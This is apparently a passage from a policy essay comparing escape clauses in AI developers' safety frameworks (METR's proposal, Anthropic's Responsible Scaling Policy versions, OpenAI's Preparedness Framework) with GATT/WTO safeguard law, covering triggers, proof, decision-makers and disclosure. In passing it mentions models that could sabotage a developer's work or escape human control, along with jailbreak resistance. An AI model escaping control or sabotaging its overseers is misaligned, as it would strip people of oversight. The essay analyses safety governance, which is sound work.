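Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework contained a looser statement. The company argued that some safeguards do much less good for society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It later removed part of this wording. The statement did not specify what a rival would have to do before Google DeepMind could invoke it, or require the company to announce anything, so the company could have relied on it without outsiders noticing.

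The hints in the frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are weaker still, and lie in how the companies measure risk. Meta reserves its highest risk level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon's threshold for weapons concerns help beyond what public research and tools provide. Under definitions like these, a dangerous model from one company can make another company's equally capable model look less risky. The second company may then never reach its threshold, and so have no commitment to suspend.

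A fixed baseline prevents this drift. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy compared the help a model could give in making weapons with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021. A rival's new release changes neither baseline. A company that wants to relax its safeguards because of a rival therefore has to say so openly, which is a good reason to prefer an explicit clause to a flexible definition of risk.

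### The clauses compared

Only METR, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote clauses detailed enough to compare part by part.

| | METR's proposal (2023) | Anthropic's version 2.2 (2025) | OpenAI's version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Other developers' scaling poses unacceptable risk, and other remedies have failed | A rival has passed or will soon pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | OpenAI confirms that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |
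| **Decider** | The developer | Not stated; the board, if this counts as a policy change | Not stated; OpenAI's leadership normally makes final decisions on safeguards |
| **Disclosure** | Tell employees, board and authorities that scaling is no longer safe | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including Anthropic's | Acknowledge the adjustment publicly and support the comparison with the rival |
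| **Other cost or limit** | Keep testing, and work for limits on all developers | Invest significantly in the case for US regulation | Stay more protective than the rival, with no meaningful rise in overall risk |
| **Time limit** | None | None | None |
| **Return** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The last two rows are the most striking, because even the original GATT clause let a measure last only as long as necessary. An AI developer that lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses could keep them low after the rival had improved, without violating the clause.

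There is no public record of a company formally invoking any of these clauses. OpenAI would have had to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, so a formal use should be visible, but outsiders would not see if it had simply been more lenient in an ordinary assessment. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen, and its July 2026 policy contains the same sentence. By then Anthropic had removed its clause without ever using it.

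### How Anthropic replaced its clause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, amended the policy rather than suspending it. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the more demanding safeguards are now among the recommendations, including security at roughly the level needed to stop states from stealing a model's weights.

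Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with high safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts with lower safeguards and promises to raise them if competitors do too or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

At the lower level, Anthropic still commits to keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones, for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. For models that could sabotage the company's own work, it will publish what it knows about their abilities and tendencies and how it monitors them. For models that can automate AI research, it promises ambitious security projects, detailed records of its internal AI development and systematic tests of how its models behave. It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals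 it describes as ambitious but achievable. These goals are explicitly not hard commitments, and nothing in this part of the policy requires Anthropic to delay a model if it misses them.

The promises to delay in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026, are in Appendix A, which lists commitments that depend on competitors. Two of the appendix's three scenarios can require delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

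If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. A delay uses up the lead, so the size of the lead limits how long this commitment can bind.

In the second scenario, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has highly capable models, or is close to having them, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can. In the remaining scenario, a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

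Suppose Anthropic has just finished a highly capable model. One rival is a month behind and has excellent safeguards, and another is two months behind and has poor ones. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic lacks a clear lead, and the second does not apply because one of its rivals is unsafe. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to wait for its own safeguards unless it openly invoked footnote 17 and accepted the consequences. Under version 3.4, no commitment to delay applies. A crowded race with at least one careless competitor also seems more likely than either case in which a commitment does apply.

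The change also moves the burden of proof. Under the old policy, if Anthropic did not know what its rivals were doing, it had no grounds for using the clause, so the high safeguards remained. Now the stricter commitments apply only if it has clear or strong evidence about rivals, so uncertainty mostly leaves them inactive. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

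Appendix A has changed little since February. In April 2026, version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic described its April changes as mostly clarifications. The July version changed the threshold for automated research, on which both promises to delay depend. Anthropic explained that it would not consider the threshold crossed if the overall pace of progress was constant or slowing, even if AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. AI could therefore do a large share of the research without either promise applying.

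### Why Anthropic gave up the old policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change: it had struggled to tell whether models had crossed the thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which concluded that meeting RAND's highest security standard was not currently possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

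Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting, argues that the old commitments distorted the company's assessment of risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require it to slow down or pause alone. That would do the company great damage and, in his view, little good for anyone else. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he did not want to rely on the company continuing to resist the pressure.

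Anthropic had an escape clause, which is supposed to reduce this kind of pressure, but by Karnofsky's account the pressure was there anyway. One likely explanation is that the clause applied only if a rival passed the threshold, so it would not have helped in the case that worried the company. Another is that people inside and outside Anthropic had come to regard the policy as a hard promise despite the footnote, which would have made using the clause very embarrassing. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against this clause than against escape clauses in general.

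Karnofsky's second reason is that the targets were unattainable. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure a model's weights against states in that time except pausing, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. The ASL-3 target for resisting jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help) had been ambitious but achievable, and teams across the company had worked hard to meet it. The next targets did not inspire the same effort. Staff could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope the threshold was still a long way off.

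### The grey zone

The third reason bears most directly on escape clauses. METR's proposal assumed that a developer would at some point know that its models were dangerous and be able to say so. Karnofsky, who helped design the proposal, now thinks this assumption was a mistake. He describes a wide grey zone in which a developer can no longer show that the risk from a model is low but cannot show that it is high either.

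Biological risk is Karnofsky's main example. By early 2026, Anthropic reported, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests does not prove that a model would help an amateur in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study finishes. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, and nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

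The grey zone is a particular problem because the old policy required Anthropic to act as if a model had crossed a threshold whenever it could not show that the model was safely below it. This is a sensible precaution when it leads to an extra safeguard, but at the higher thresholds it could lead to a pause. Anthropic would have to pause as soon as it could no longer rule out danger, while governments and competitors would want positive evidence of danger before they did anything comparable. That evidence might arrive years later or never.

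Karnofsky concludes that invoking the escape clause would have alarmed nobody. Other people had imagined that it would be productive for a leading company to announce that AI was now unsafe and that competition prevented it from stopping. He expected the announcement to teach other developers that a company could drop its safety commitments without consequence when they became inconvenient. He did not think it would obviously have been wrong to keep the old policy until the clause was needed. But waiting would have left the staff with two incompatible plans, and invoking the clause at the last minute would probably have sent a worse signal than a change the company had thought through in advance.

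The evidence for the grey zone is fairly good, at least for biological risk. The claim that nobody would have cared is an untested prediction, because no company has used a clause. Williams and Freund think an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have prompted others to act. They do not expect the same effect from a Risk Report that finds unacceptable risk but still justifies a release.

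Reactions would also depend on what the company had done beforehand. An announcement would be harder to dismiss if the company had spent years explaining the danger. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes strong regulation is the only solution, it should do more to secure it, and that its efforts so far seem to fall short of what its own reasoning implies.

The grey zone shows that METR's wording needs revision. A developer that doesn't know whether its models are dangerous cannot honestly declare that they are, but it could declare that it can no longer show that the risk is low and is going ahead anyway. That statement is less dramatic, but a company would still be reluctant to make it, and would not have to wait for proof of danger before doing so.

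### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people had understood the policy, with good reason, as a promise that Anthropic would stop if it could not make its models safe. The introduction to version 2.2 called it a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. One critic said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Others said that people had chosen careers partly because of it. These critics argue that if Anthropic had meant to hold back only as long as its competitors did, it could have said so in the main text.

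Karnofsky, who had been pushing for the change since February 2025, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, that escape clauses were part of the idea from the beginning, and that he never saw a voluntary pause by one company as a central goal. He also says he has seen surprisingly few specific examples of who promised what and who relied on it. He rejects the suggestion that Anthropic can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, but accepts that the original policy gave a misleading impression of being binding and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

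The two sides agree on most of the facts, and whether Anthropic broke a promise depends largely on what one thinks it promised. The written policy allowed the board to approve amendments, and nothing in the published record shows that Anthropic released a model in breach of version 2.2 before replacing that version, so in that sense it broke no rule. But a promise can consist of more than its amendment procedure. Anthropic gained trust from people who believed that it would stop, and Williams and Freund note that it failed to correct them. It is reasonable for those people to feel let down and to put less weight on the company's next commitments.

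Footnote 17 is only a partial defence. Anthropic warned there that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without adequate safeguards of its own. The new policy goes much further by allowing Anthropic to reach a threshold first, without the old safeguards and without showing that it adds only a little to the risk from others. Even a careful reader of version 2.2 and its footnotes would not have expected this.

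Several critics nevertheless gave the company credit for announcing the change before it needed to release a model that the old policy would have blocked. If it had waited until then, it would have been much harder to believe that the change was about anything other than that release.

### Whether keeping the clause would have been better

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably after studying it. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. This worries them less because they already doubted that the company would pause and because the commitment had always been conditional. They value the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the Roadmap, which gives outsiders concrete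 goals to check. Both rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. They also think the company could have made more unconditional promises with little downside, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. They conclude that whether the change turns out well depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

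They compare three courses that were open to Anthropic. It could have kept the commitment and paused, and would then have fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when it was due to pause. Or it could have dropped the commitment, explained why, and added other measures. They prefer the last, because a company with an escape clause based on marginal risk has a reason to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't.

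That objection is strong against footnote 17, which let Anthropic judge its own added risk and required no particular evidence. It is weaker against escape clauses in general, since a clause could use a different trigger or leave the judgement to someone else. Dropping the commitment also does not entirely remove the incentive. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still allows the company to go ahead partly because other developers' models already impose a high level of risk. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, which otherwise needs only the approval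 of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

These requirements are more detailed than anything in footnote 17. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from others, which preserves part of the admission that METR wanted in 2023. The new policy has a better escape procedure than the old one, but the procedure no longer suspends anything. Anthropic could not go ahead on that argument without approval from the board and the trust, but once they approved, it would not have to return to a stricter standard, because the policy no longer commits it to one.

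## What must be shown before a commitment may be suspended

OpenAI's clause requires it to "rigorously confirm" a rival's conduct, but OpenAI has not explained what evidence would be enough. Governments have argued over a similar question in trade law since 1950. They found the trigger in Article XIX of the GATT easy to meet at first and very hard to meet fifty years later, although its wording had hardly changed.

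### The hat case

A government that invokes Article XIX of the GATT has to show that developments were unforeseen, that imports increased, that a domestic industry suffered or faced serious injury, and that the imports caused the injury or threat. The first dispute over these conditions arose when the United States suspended its concession on felt hats in 1950. Czechoslovakia, one of the exporting countries, complained, and a working party of eight governments, including the two in dispute, examined the case.

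According to the GATT record of the discussion, the working party decided that a country invoking the clause had to respect its conditions and that the treaty's members could judge whether it had. The working party rejected a suggestion that the invoking country should judge this for itself and that other countries could only ask for compensation.

Imports were substantially higher in 1948–50 than in 1946 and 1947, according to the WTO's *Assured Life of Tariff Concessions with regard to Article XIX*, a summary of the case. It was less clear whether anyone should have foreseen the rise. Every member of the working party except the United States agreed that a development was unforeseen if it occurred after the concession and the concession's negotiators could not reasonably have been expected to foresee it. A change in hat fashions did not qualify in itself, but the working party accepted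 that American officials in 1947 could not have known how strongly the new fashion would favour imported hats.

The working party was most lenient about injury. The data were inconclusive, and it thought that the seriousness of an injury was partly a social judgement. A government might reasonably give more weight to its producers' fears than an international body would, for instance where hat workers had few other jobs available. The WTO guide to Article XIX records that the working party gave the United States "the benefit of any reasonable doubt" and concluded that Czechoslovakia had failed to prove the absence of serious injury. The exporter therefore had to disprove the emergency, using facts that the importing government could collect much more easily.

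### How the Appellate Body tightened the test

After the hat case, governments gradually stopped applying the condition about unforeseen developments. In *The Persistent Puzzles of Safeguards*, Sykes (2004) explains that the negotiators of 1947 expected a new organisation to replace the GATT within a few years, so it made sense to ask what they had foreseen. After decades and several rounds of negotiation, it was hard to say who should have foreseen what, and when. Both the American safeguards law of 1974 and the 1994 *Agreement on Safeguards* omit the condition.

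In *Argentina – Footwear* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, revived the requirement of unforeseen developments. A lower panel had concluded that the negotiators of the 1994 agreement dropped it on purpose. The Appellate Body replied that the negotiators would have said so if they had meant to drop it, and that Article XIX and the 1994 agreement apply together. A government must therefore demonstrate unforeseen developments as a matter of fact. However, the developments need only have been unexpected, which is easier to show than that nobody could have predicted them.

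The Appellate Body also made the condition about imports stricter. Argentina had compared footwear imports at the start and end of a five-year period, which concealed a steady decline from 1994 onwards and made the result depend on which years were chosen. The Appellate Body ruled that an increase must be "recent enough, sudden enough, sharp enough, and significant enough" to cause or threaten serious injury.

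Two years later, in *US – Lamb* (2001), the WTO's Appellate Body considered when a government must produce its proof. The United States had restricted lamb imports after an investigation by its International Trade Commission. The Commission had noticed that imports were shifting from frozen to fresh meat and towards larger cuts, but had not explained why these changes were unexpected. The United States argued that readers could infer this from the findings, and that it could demonstrate the point during the dispute. The Appellate Body held that a government must demonstrate the point before it restricts imports, in the investigators' published report. The Commission had finished its report in April 1999, eight months before the footwear ruling, so it could not have taken that ruling into account.

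The same ruling set a high standard for injury. Serious injury is a "significant overall impairment" of an industry, which is more than the "material injury" that justifies duties on dumped or subsidised goods. The Appellate Body required more because exporters hit by a safeguard measure have done nothing unfair. A future injury must be about to happen, and the prediction must rest on facts. Recent figures are usually the best guide, but investigators must compare them with the whole period, because a decline may be a return to normal after unusually good years. The figures must also represent the right industry. The Commission had counted farmers who raised lambs as producers of lamb meat, and it admitted that its data on them did not come from a statistically valid sample.

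The Commission had the most trouble with causation. It had considered six other possible causes of the industry's difficulties and found none more important than imports, but the Appellate Body wanted it to separate the harm done by each cause. For example, the Commission wrote that the end of a wool subsidy had "hurt" lamb growers, but did not explain how badly. Without an estimate, it might have blamed imports for harm caused by losing the subsidy.

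In 1951, Czechoslovakia lost because it could not disprove injury. By 2001 the burden of proof had reversed, and the United States lost because its own report had gaps.

### Whether the test became impossible to meet

Sykes described the safeguard rules as "nearly insurmountable hurdles" and pointed out that the Appellate Body had ruled against every safeguard measure it had reviewed. He objected above all to the causation test. The quantity of imports is the difference between what domestic buyers want and what domestic producers supply at the going price, so it results from other forces and does not itself cause injury. If domestic producers' costs rise, for example, they make less and imports fill the gap. The rising costs cause both the increase in imports and the injury to the industry. Sykes therefore thinks investigators cannot separate injury due to imports from injury due to other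 factors. The original test made more sense because it treated the tariff concession as the cause, and investigators could ask whether the industry would have suffered without it.

Zhou and Fang (2023), in *‘Unforeseen Developments’ Before and After US*, defend the condition about unforeseen developments. They reviewed all 14 safeguard disputes decided between 1995 and 2022. Governments failed the condition in ten and met it in one, and tribunals made no finding on it in the other three. The condition is less strict than this record suggests. In seven of the ten failures, the investigators had ignored it or barely explained how it was met. In the other three, which concerned American, Indian and European restrictions on steel, the panels accepted that the developments were unforeseen but found too little evidence that they had increased imports of the particular products. More data could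 have remedied this.

The one success came in 2021, for an American restriction on solar products. Zhou and Fang think the panel was far too generous. It accepted that the United States had not foreseen China's industrial policies, even though China was already promoting solar power in its five-year plans while it negotiated to join the WTO.

These assessments are compatible because they concern different conditions. Most governments would pass the test for unforeseen developments if they did more work, but the causal question has no answer, however much work they do. The disputes are also a poor guide to how often governments use the clause successfully, since exporters challenge few measures.

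Sykes takes no position on whether safeguard measures are desirable, but he warns that governments unable to use the clause may do something worse. In the last years of the GATT, they often persuaded exporting countries to limit their own sales through informal agreements with no fixed limits on scope or duration. The exporters shared in the profits from higher prices, so nobody had much reason to complain. An AI developer facing a trigger it cannot meet could avoid the commitment even more easily, by interpreting a borderline test result generously.

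It makes sense for an AI clause to require that the change came after the commitment, rather than that it was "unforeseen". METR, Anthropic and OpenAI all foresaw that a rival might release a dangerous model, which is why they wrote their clauses. But a developer that knew its rivals had weak safeguards when it made a commitment should not be able to cite the same weakness a year later. It might fairly cite a much greater weakness, as in the hat case, where the scale of the change mattered more than its nature. A developer could publish a short description of its rivals' models and safeguards on the day it makes the commitment. This would provide a baseline for judging later changes, which trade law lost when governments stopped asking what negotiators had expected.

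### Free choice below a ceiling, proof above it

Proof takes time and money, so a sensible agreement would not require it for every small adjustment. In Beshkar and Bond's model, a government may choose any tariff up to an agreed ceiling without explaining itself. To exceed the ceiling, it must pay for an investigation that reveals how much political pressure it is under. It may then charge the tariff that is best for both countries together at that level of pressure.

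The value of this arrangement depends on how far the government's own choice would differ from the jointly best one. Let θ be the extra weight that it gives to its producers' profits. If θ is 0.2, a dollar of profit counts as $1.20. The jointly best tariff is

θ ÷ (2 − θ) = 0.2 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 11 percent.

The government would set a higher tariff if it could choose freely, because foreign exporters bear part of the cost. In an example with a fairly strong foreign industry (a value of 3 for the model's measure of comparative advantage), a country with 5 percent of the combined market would choose a tariff of about 13.5 percent. A country with 25 percent would choose about 22 percent, because it has more power to push down the price it pays foreigners. Free choice therefore does little harm when the country is small, but much more when it is large. The best agreement gives the larger importer a lower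 ceiling and lets it use the escape clause more often, at least while it has less than half the market.

WTO members' tariffs broadly fit this pattern. In 2007, members charged tariffs below their ceilings on 54 percent of the product lines that Beshkar and Bond examined, while safeguard investigations between 1995 and 2010 covered only about 0.4 percent. Ceilings were lower, and safeguard measures more common, where the importer had more market power.

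The model also shows how serious an emergency should be before a government may escape. An investigation is worthwhile only if

joint benefit of the best tariff − cost of investigating ≥ joint benefit of staying at the ceiling.

The importing government would want to escape sooner than this because it ignores the exporters' losses. The agreement must therefore set a stricter threshold than the government would choose, which Beshkar and Bond compare to the rule that injury must be "serious". Cheaper investigations allow a lower threshold for escape. They also allow a lower ceiling, because a government that can easily prove a real emergency needs less discretion.

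A safety framework could work the same way. The developer could change its safeguards freely as long as its estimate of the risk stayed below a ceiling, but would have to prove its case before exceeding it. The ceiling should be low where outsiders would bear most of the harm, as with biological weapons, because a developer's interests differ most from the public's there. Better tests would also let developers accept stricter commitments, since they could more easily show that an exception was justified. Beshkar and Bond assume that an investigation reveals the truth, but AI developers often cannot establish it about their own models, let alone a rival's. The ceiling therefore matters more, and the option to exceed it less, than in Beshkar and Bond's model.

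### Why political pressure is not the trigger

Governments mostly use safeguard measures because they are under political pressure, yet neither Article XIX nor the 1994 agreement makes pressure a condition for using them. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Agreements* (Buzard, 2014) offers an explanation: if a government may suspend its commitments whenever it is under enough pressure, its industries have a strong reason to apply that pressure.

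In Buzard's model, the pressure on a government depends partly on how much an industry spends on lobbying, whereas most models take that pressure as given. If an outside authority enforces a fixed tariff, lobbying cannot change it, so the industry spends nothing. Suppose instead that a clause grants the jointly best tariff for whatever pressure the government is under. By Buzard's equations, if the industry lobbied until the government gave the industry's profits one and a half times the normal weight, the tariff would rise from zero to about two-thirds of the level that stops all trade. Those profits would rise by about 22 percent, and the industry would willingly spend a large part of that gain on lobbying, so the clause would help create the emergencies it was meant to relieve.

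The 1994 agreement instead requires investigators to examine measurable facts: the size and speed of the increase in imports, their share of the market, and the industry's sales, production, productivity, use of capacity, profits and employment. Investigators must evaluate every item, and the panel in the footwear case faulted Argentina for neglecting productivity and the use of capacity. An industry can influence some of these figures, but usually only by damaging its own business.

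A clause that let an AI developer suspend a commitment under "severe competitive pressure" would have the weakness that Buzard describes. Executives who wanted an early release could create the pressure themselves by promising customers a date or raising money on forecasts that depended on that date. Investors could add to the pressure by threatening to move their money to a less cautious company. The pressure would then be real, so nobody would have to lie about it.

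### Three things a developer would have to know about its rival

Anthropic's old clause and OpenAI's current one avoid this problem by referring to a rival's conduct. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), divides the judgement these clauses require into three steps. At each step, the likely mistakes favour lowering safeguards.

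The developer first has to determine whether the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, and it may overestimate the model. Developers can find even their own systems hard to assess, as Anthropic did when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. For a rival's model, they may have to rely on published results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. A forecast is even harder to support, because by the standard of *US – Lamb* the developer would need facts showing that the rival was about to cross the threshold, and it will rarely have such facts about an unreleased model.

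Next, the developer has to determine whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and it may underestimate them. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and others don't show in the model's behavior. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

Finally, the developer must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon and a rival's unprotected model can already provide it. A second unprotected model adds no risk only if the terrorist knows about the first one, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models have different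 strengths that a user can combine. A terrorist might also choose a famous model over a more dangerous one that few people have heard of.

The argument is weaker for accidents. If a model gives harmful medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use it, so a second careless company harms additional people. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99 percent, almost double the chance for a single model. The models might also interact in ways that increase the danger.

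All three judgements have to be right. A developer that is 80 percent confident of each, given that the earlier ones are correct, should be only about 51 percent confident of the conclusion (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 90 percent for each, the figure is 73 percent. Competitive pressure could also bias all three judgements in the same direction, since a company that wants to release a model has reason to think highly of its own safeguards and poorly of its rival's.

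The third step is somewhat like the causation test that Sykes criticised. If a terrorist uses two models together, there may be no correct way to divide the harm between them. A clause that required precise proof of each model's contribution would probably be unusable, but the clause must require more than a bare assertion to be worth anything. A better rule would require the developer to publish its reasoning for each kind of threat before it lowers any safeguards, and would exclude accidents and loss of control.

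The case for suspension is strongest when a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model, since thieves then gain little by stealing a similar one. Williams and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice appears to allow companies to compare themselves with open models when deciding how well to protect their weights. It is less clear whether companies may use the same comparison to weaken their protections against misuse.

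### Who can observe a trigger, and who can manufacture it

Besides a rival's conduct, a developer might want to suspend a commitment because a safeguard has failed, a government has ordered it to release a model, or its safety work is late. A good trigger for suspension is one that outsiders can check and that the developer cannot bring about by itself.

| Possible trigger | Who can observe it | Who could manufacture it |
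|---|---|---|
| A rival's public release | Everyone | The rival, though the developer could exaggerate the danger |
| Outside tests of the rival's model | The testers, and everyone if they publish | A developer that pays for or selects the tests |
| A finding by a government institute | The institute, and everyone if it publishes | The government, perhaps after lobbying by the developer |
| A failure of the developer's own safeguard | The developer, and sometimes attackers or researchers | The developer, through neglect |
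| A government order | The government and the developer, and everyone unless it is secret | The government, perhaps at the developer's request |
| The developer's own delay | Mainly the developer | The developer |

The developer's own delay is the worst of these triggers, because a company could meet it by understaffing its safety team and then benefit from the resulting delay. Zhou and Fang mention a similar concern in trade law, where some commentators would not let a government rely on problems it caused deliberately or through negligence. An AI clause should contain the same exclusion.

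A failed safeguard is usually a reason for more caution, since it shows that the risk is higher than the developer thought. It could justify suspending a promise to use a particular method, but only if the developer replaced that method with one that worked at least as well. Even then, outsiders would need evidence that the original method had failed despite a serious effort to make it work.

A government order differs from other grounds for suspension because the developer may have no lawful choice. The clause should cover binding orders but not requests, and certainly not contracts that the developer sought. Otherwise a developer could ask a friendly agency for the instruction it wanted. If an order is secret, the public could not tell whether the developer was obeying it or had simply stopped keeping its commitment.

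A rival's release is easy to observe but proves only that a product exists. Outside tests can provide some of the missing evidence. Companies have occasionally cooperated on evaluations, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. A government institute could go further if companies gave it confidential access. In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and compared it with the previous version. An institute with similar access to two companies' models could compare their safeguards as well as their capabilities, although a rival with weak safeguards might not want to take part.

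To support a suspension under OpenAI's clause, testers would have to run the same dangerous-capability tests on two companies' models and then try equally hard to break both sets of safeguards. A model's score on general safety tests would not show how much it could help someone build a weapon, how well the company protects its weights from theft, or how its safeguards would hold up against a determined attacker. Even the capability and safeguard tests would settle only the first two of GovAI's questions, and the second only in part, because testers cannot examine protection against theft from outside.

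## Who decides, with what notice, and how amendment differs from suspension

Under the clauses that METR, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote, the developer that wants the suspension judges the evidence about its rival. A government that wants to restrict imports through a safeguard measure also decides for itself, without needing advance approval from an international body. But it must first complete a procedure, most of which takes place in public.

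### How a government takes a safeguard measure

The 1994 *Agreement on Safeguards* allows a government to restrict imports only after its own authorities have investigated, using procedures it published beforehand. This stops the government from designing an investigation to reach the result it wants.

The authorities must give public notice and hold hearings, or an equivalent, so that importers, exporters and others can present evidence and respond to one another. The people who would pay for the restriction can argue that it is against the public interest. Otherwise the authorities would hear mainly from the industry seeking protection, which holds most of the relevant figures and has an incentive to present them selectively. Companies may request confidentiality for their data, but if a company has no good reason for secrecy and refuses to release even a summary, the authorities may disregard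 what it submitted.

The authorities then publish a report with their findings and reasoning on every relevant issue. This prevents a government from finding its reasons after it has acted, as the United States tried to do in the lamb dispute.

The government must also notify the WTO's Committee on Safeguards when it opens an investigation, finds serious injury, or decides to impose or extend a measure. It must describe the evidence, the proposed measure, the starting date and the expected duration. Before the measure takes effect, the government must offer to consult the main exporting countries. They can correct mistakes and discuss compensation while the government can still change its mind, but they can't veto the measure.

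An investigation can take many months, and an industry might collapse in the meantime. If delay would cause damage that is hard to repair, a government may impose a provisional measure after a preliminary finding of clear evidence. It must notify the committee beforehand, but can hold the consultations immediately afterwards. The provisional measure can last at most 200 days and should be a higher tariff, which the government refunds if the full investigation does not confirm the injury. Governments therefore gain less by exaggerating the urgency, and cannot use it as an excuse to skip the investigation.

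Finally, an exporting country can challenge the measure before a WTO panel. The panel reviews whether the published report justifies the measure, without repeating the investigation. This discourages careless reports, but the remedy is slow. A government that loses has to end the measure but owes no refund for the time it was in force. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, so the loser can appeal and leave the case unresolved.

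### How Anthropic and OpenAI change their frameworks

Neither company has a comparable procedure for suspending a commitment, but both have rules for changing the text. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board still decides on them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic lists the differences in a change log and publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

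Anthropic needs the trust's approval to go ahead when its justification relies heavily on the risk from competitors' models. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, including the rule that requires this approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy's implementation and decides how to interpret it, so the same official can propose changing a rule or conclude that it does not apply.

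Anthropic has several checks that operate after the fact. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and can report them to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises to report noteworthy departures, even temporary ones, from the safeguards described in its Risk Reports. This disclosure is the policy's closest equivalent to a notice of suspension, but it generally comes in the next Risk Report, which could be months later.

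At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but sets no notice period for changes and no deadline for publishing them.

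OpenAI has more formal rules for updating its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law. The Safety Advisory Group and various executives can propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material updates to the same board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the European Union. It publishes the changes and its justification within 30 days. The head of preparedness is among those who can propose updates. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

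| | Safeguard measure | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The importing government, after an investigation | The board, after consulting the trust | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Not stated; the legal department oversees updates and two boards have oversight |
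| **Notice before the change** | Notification and consultation | None required | None required | None required |
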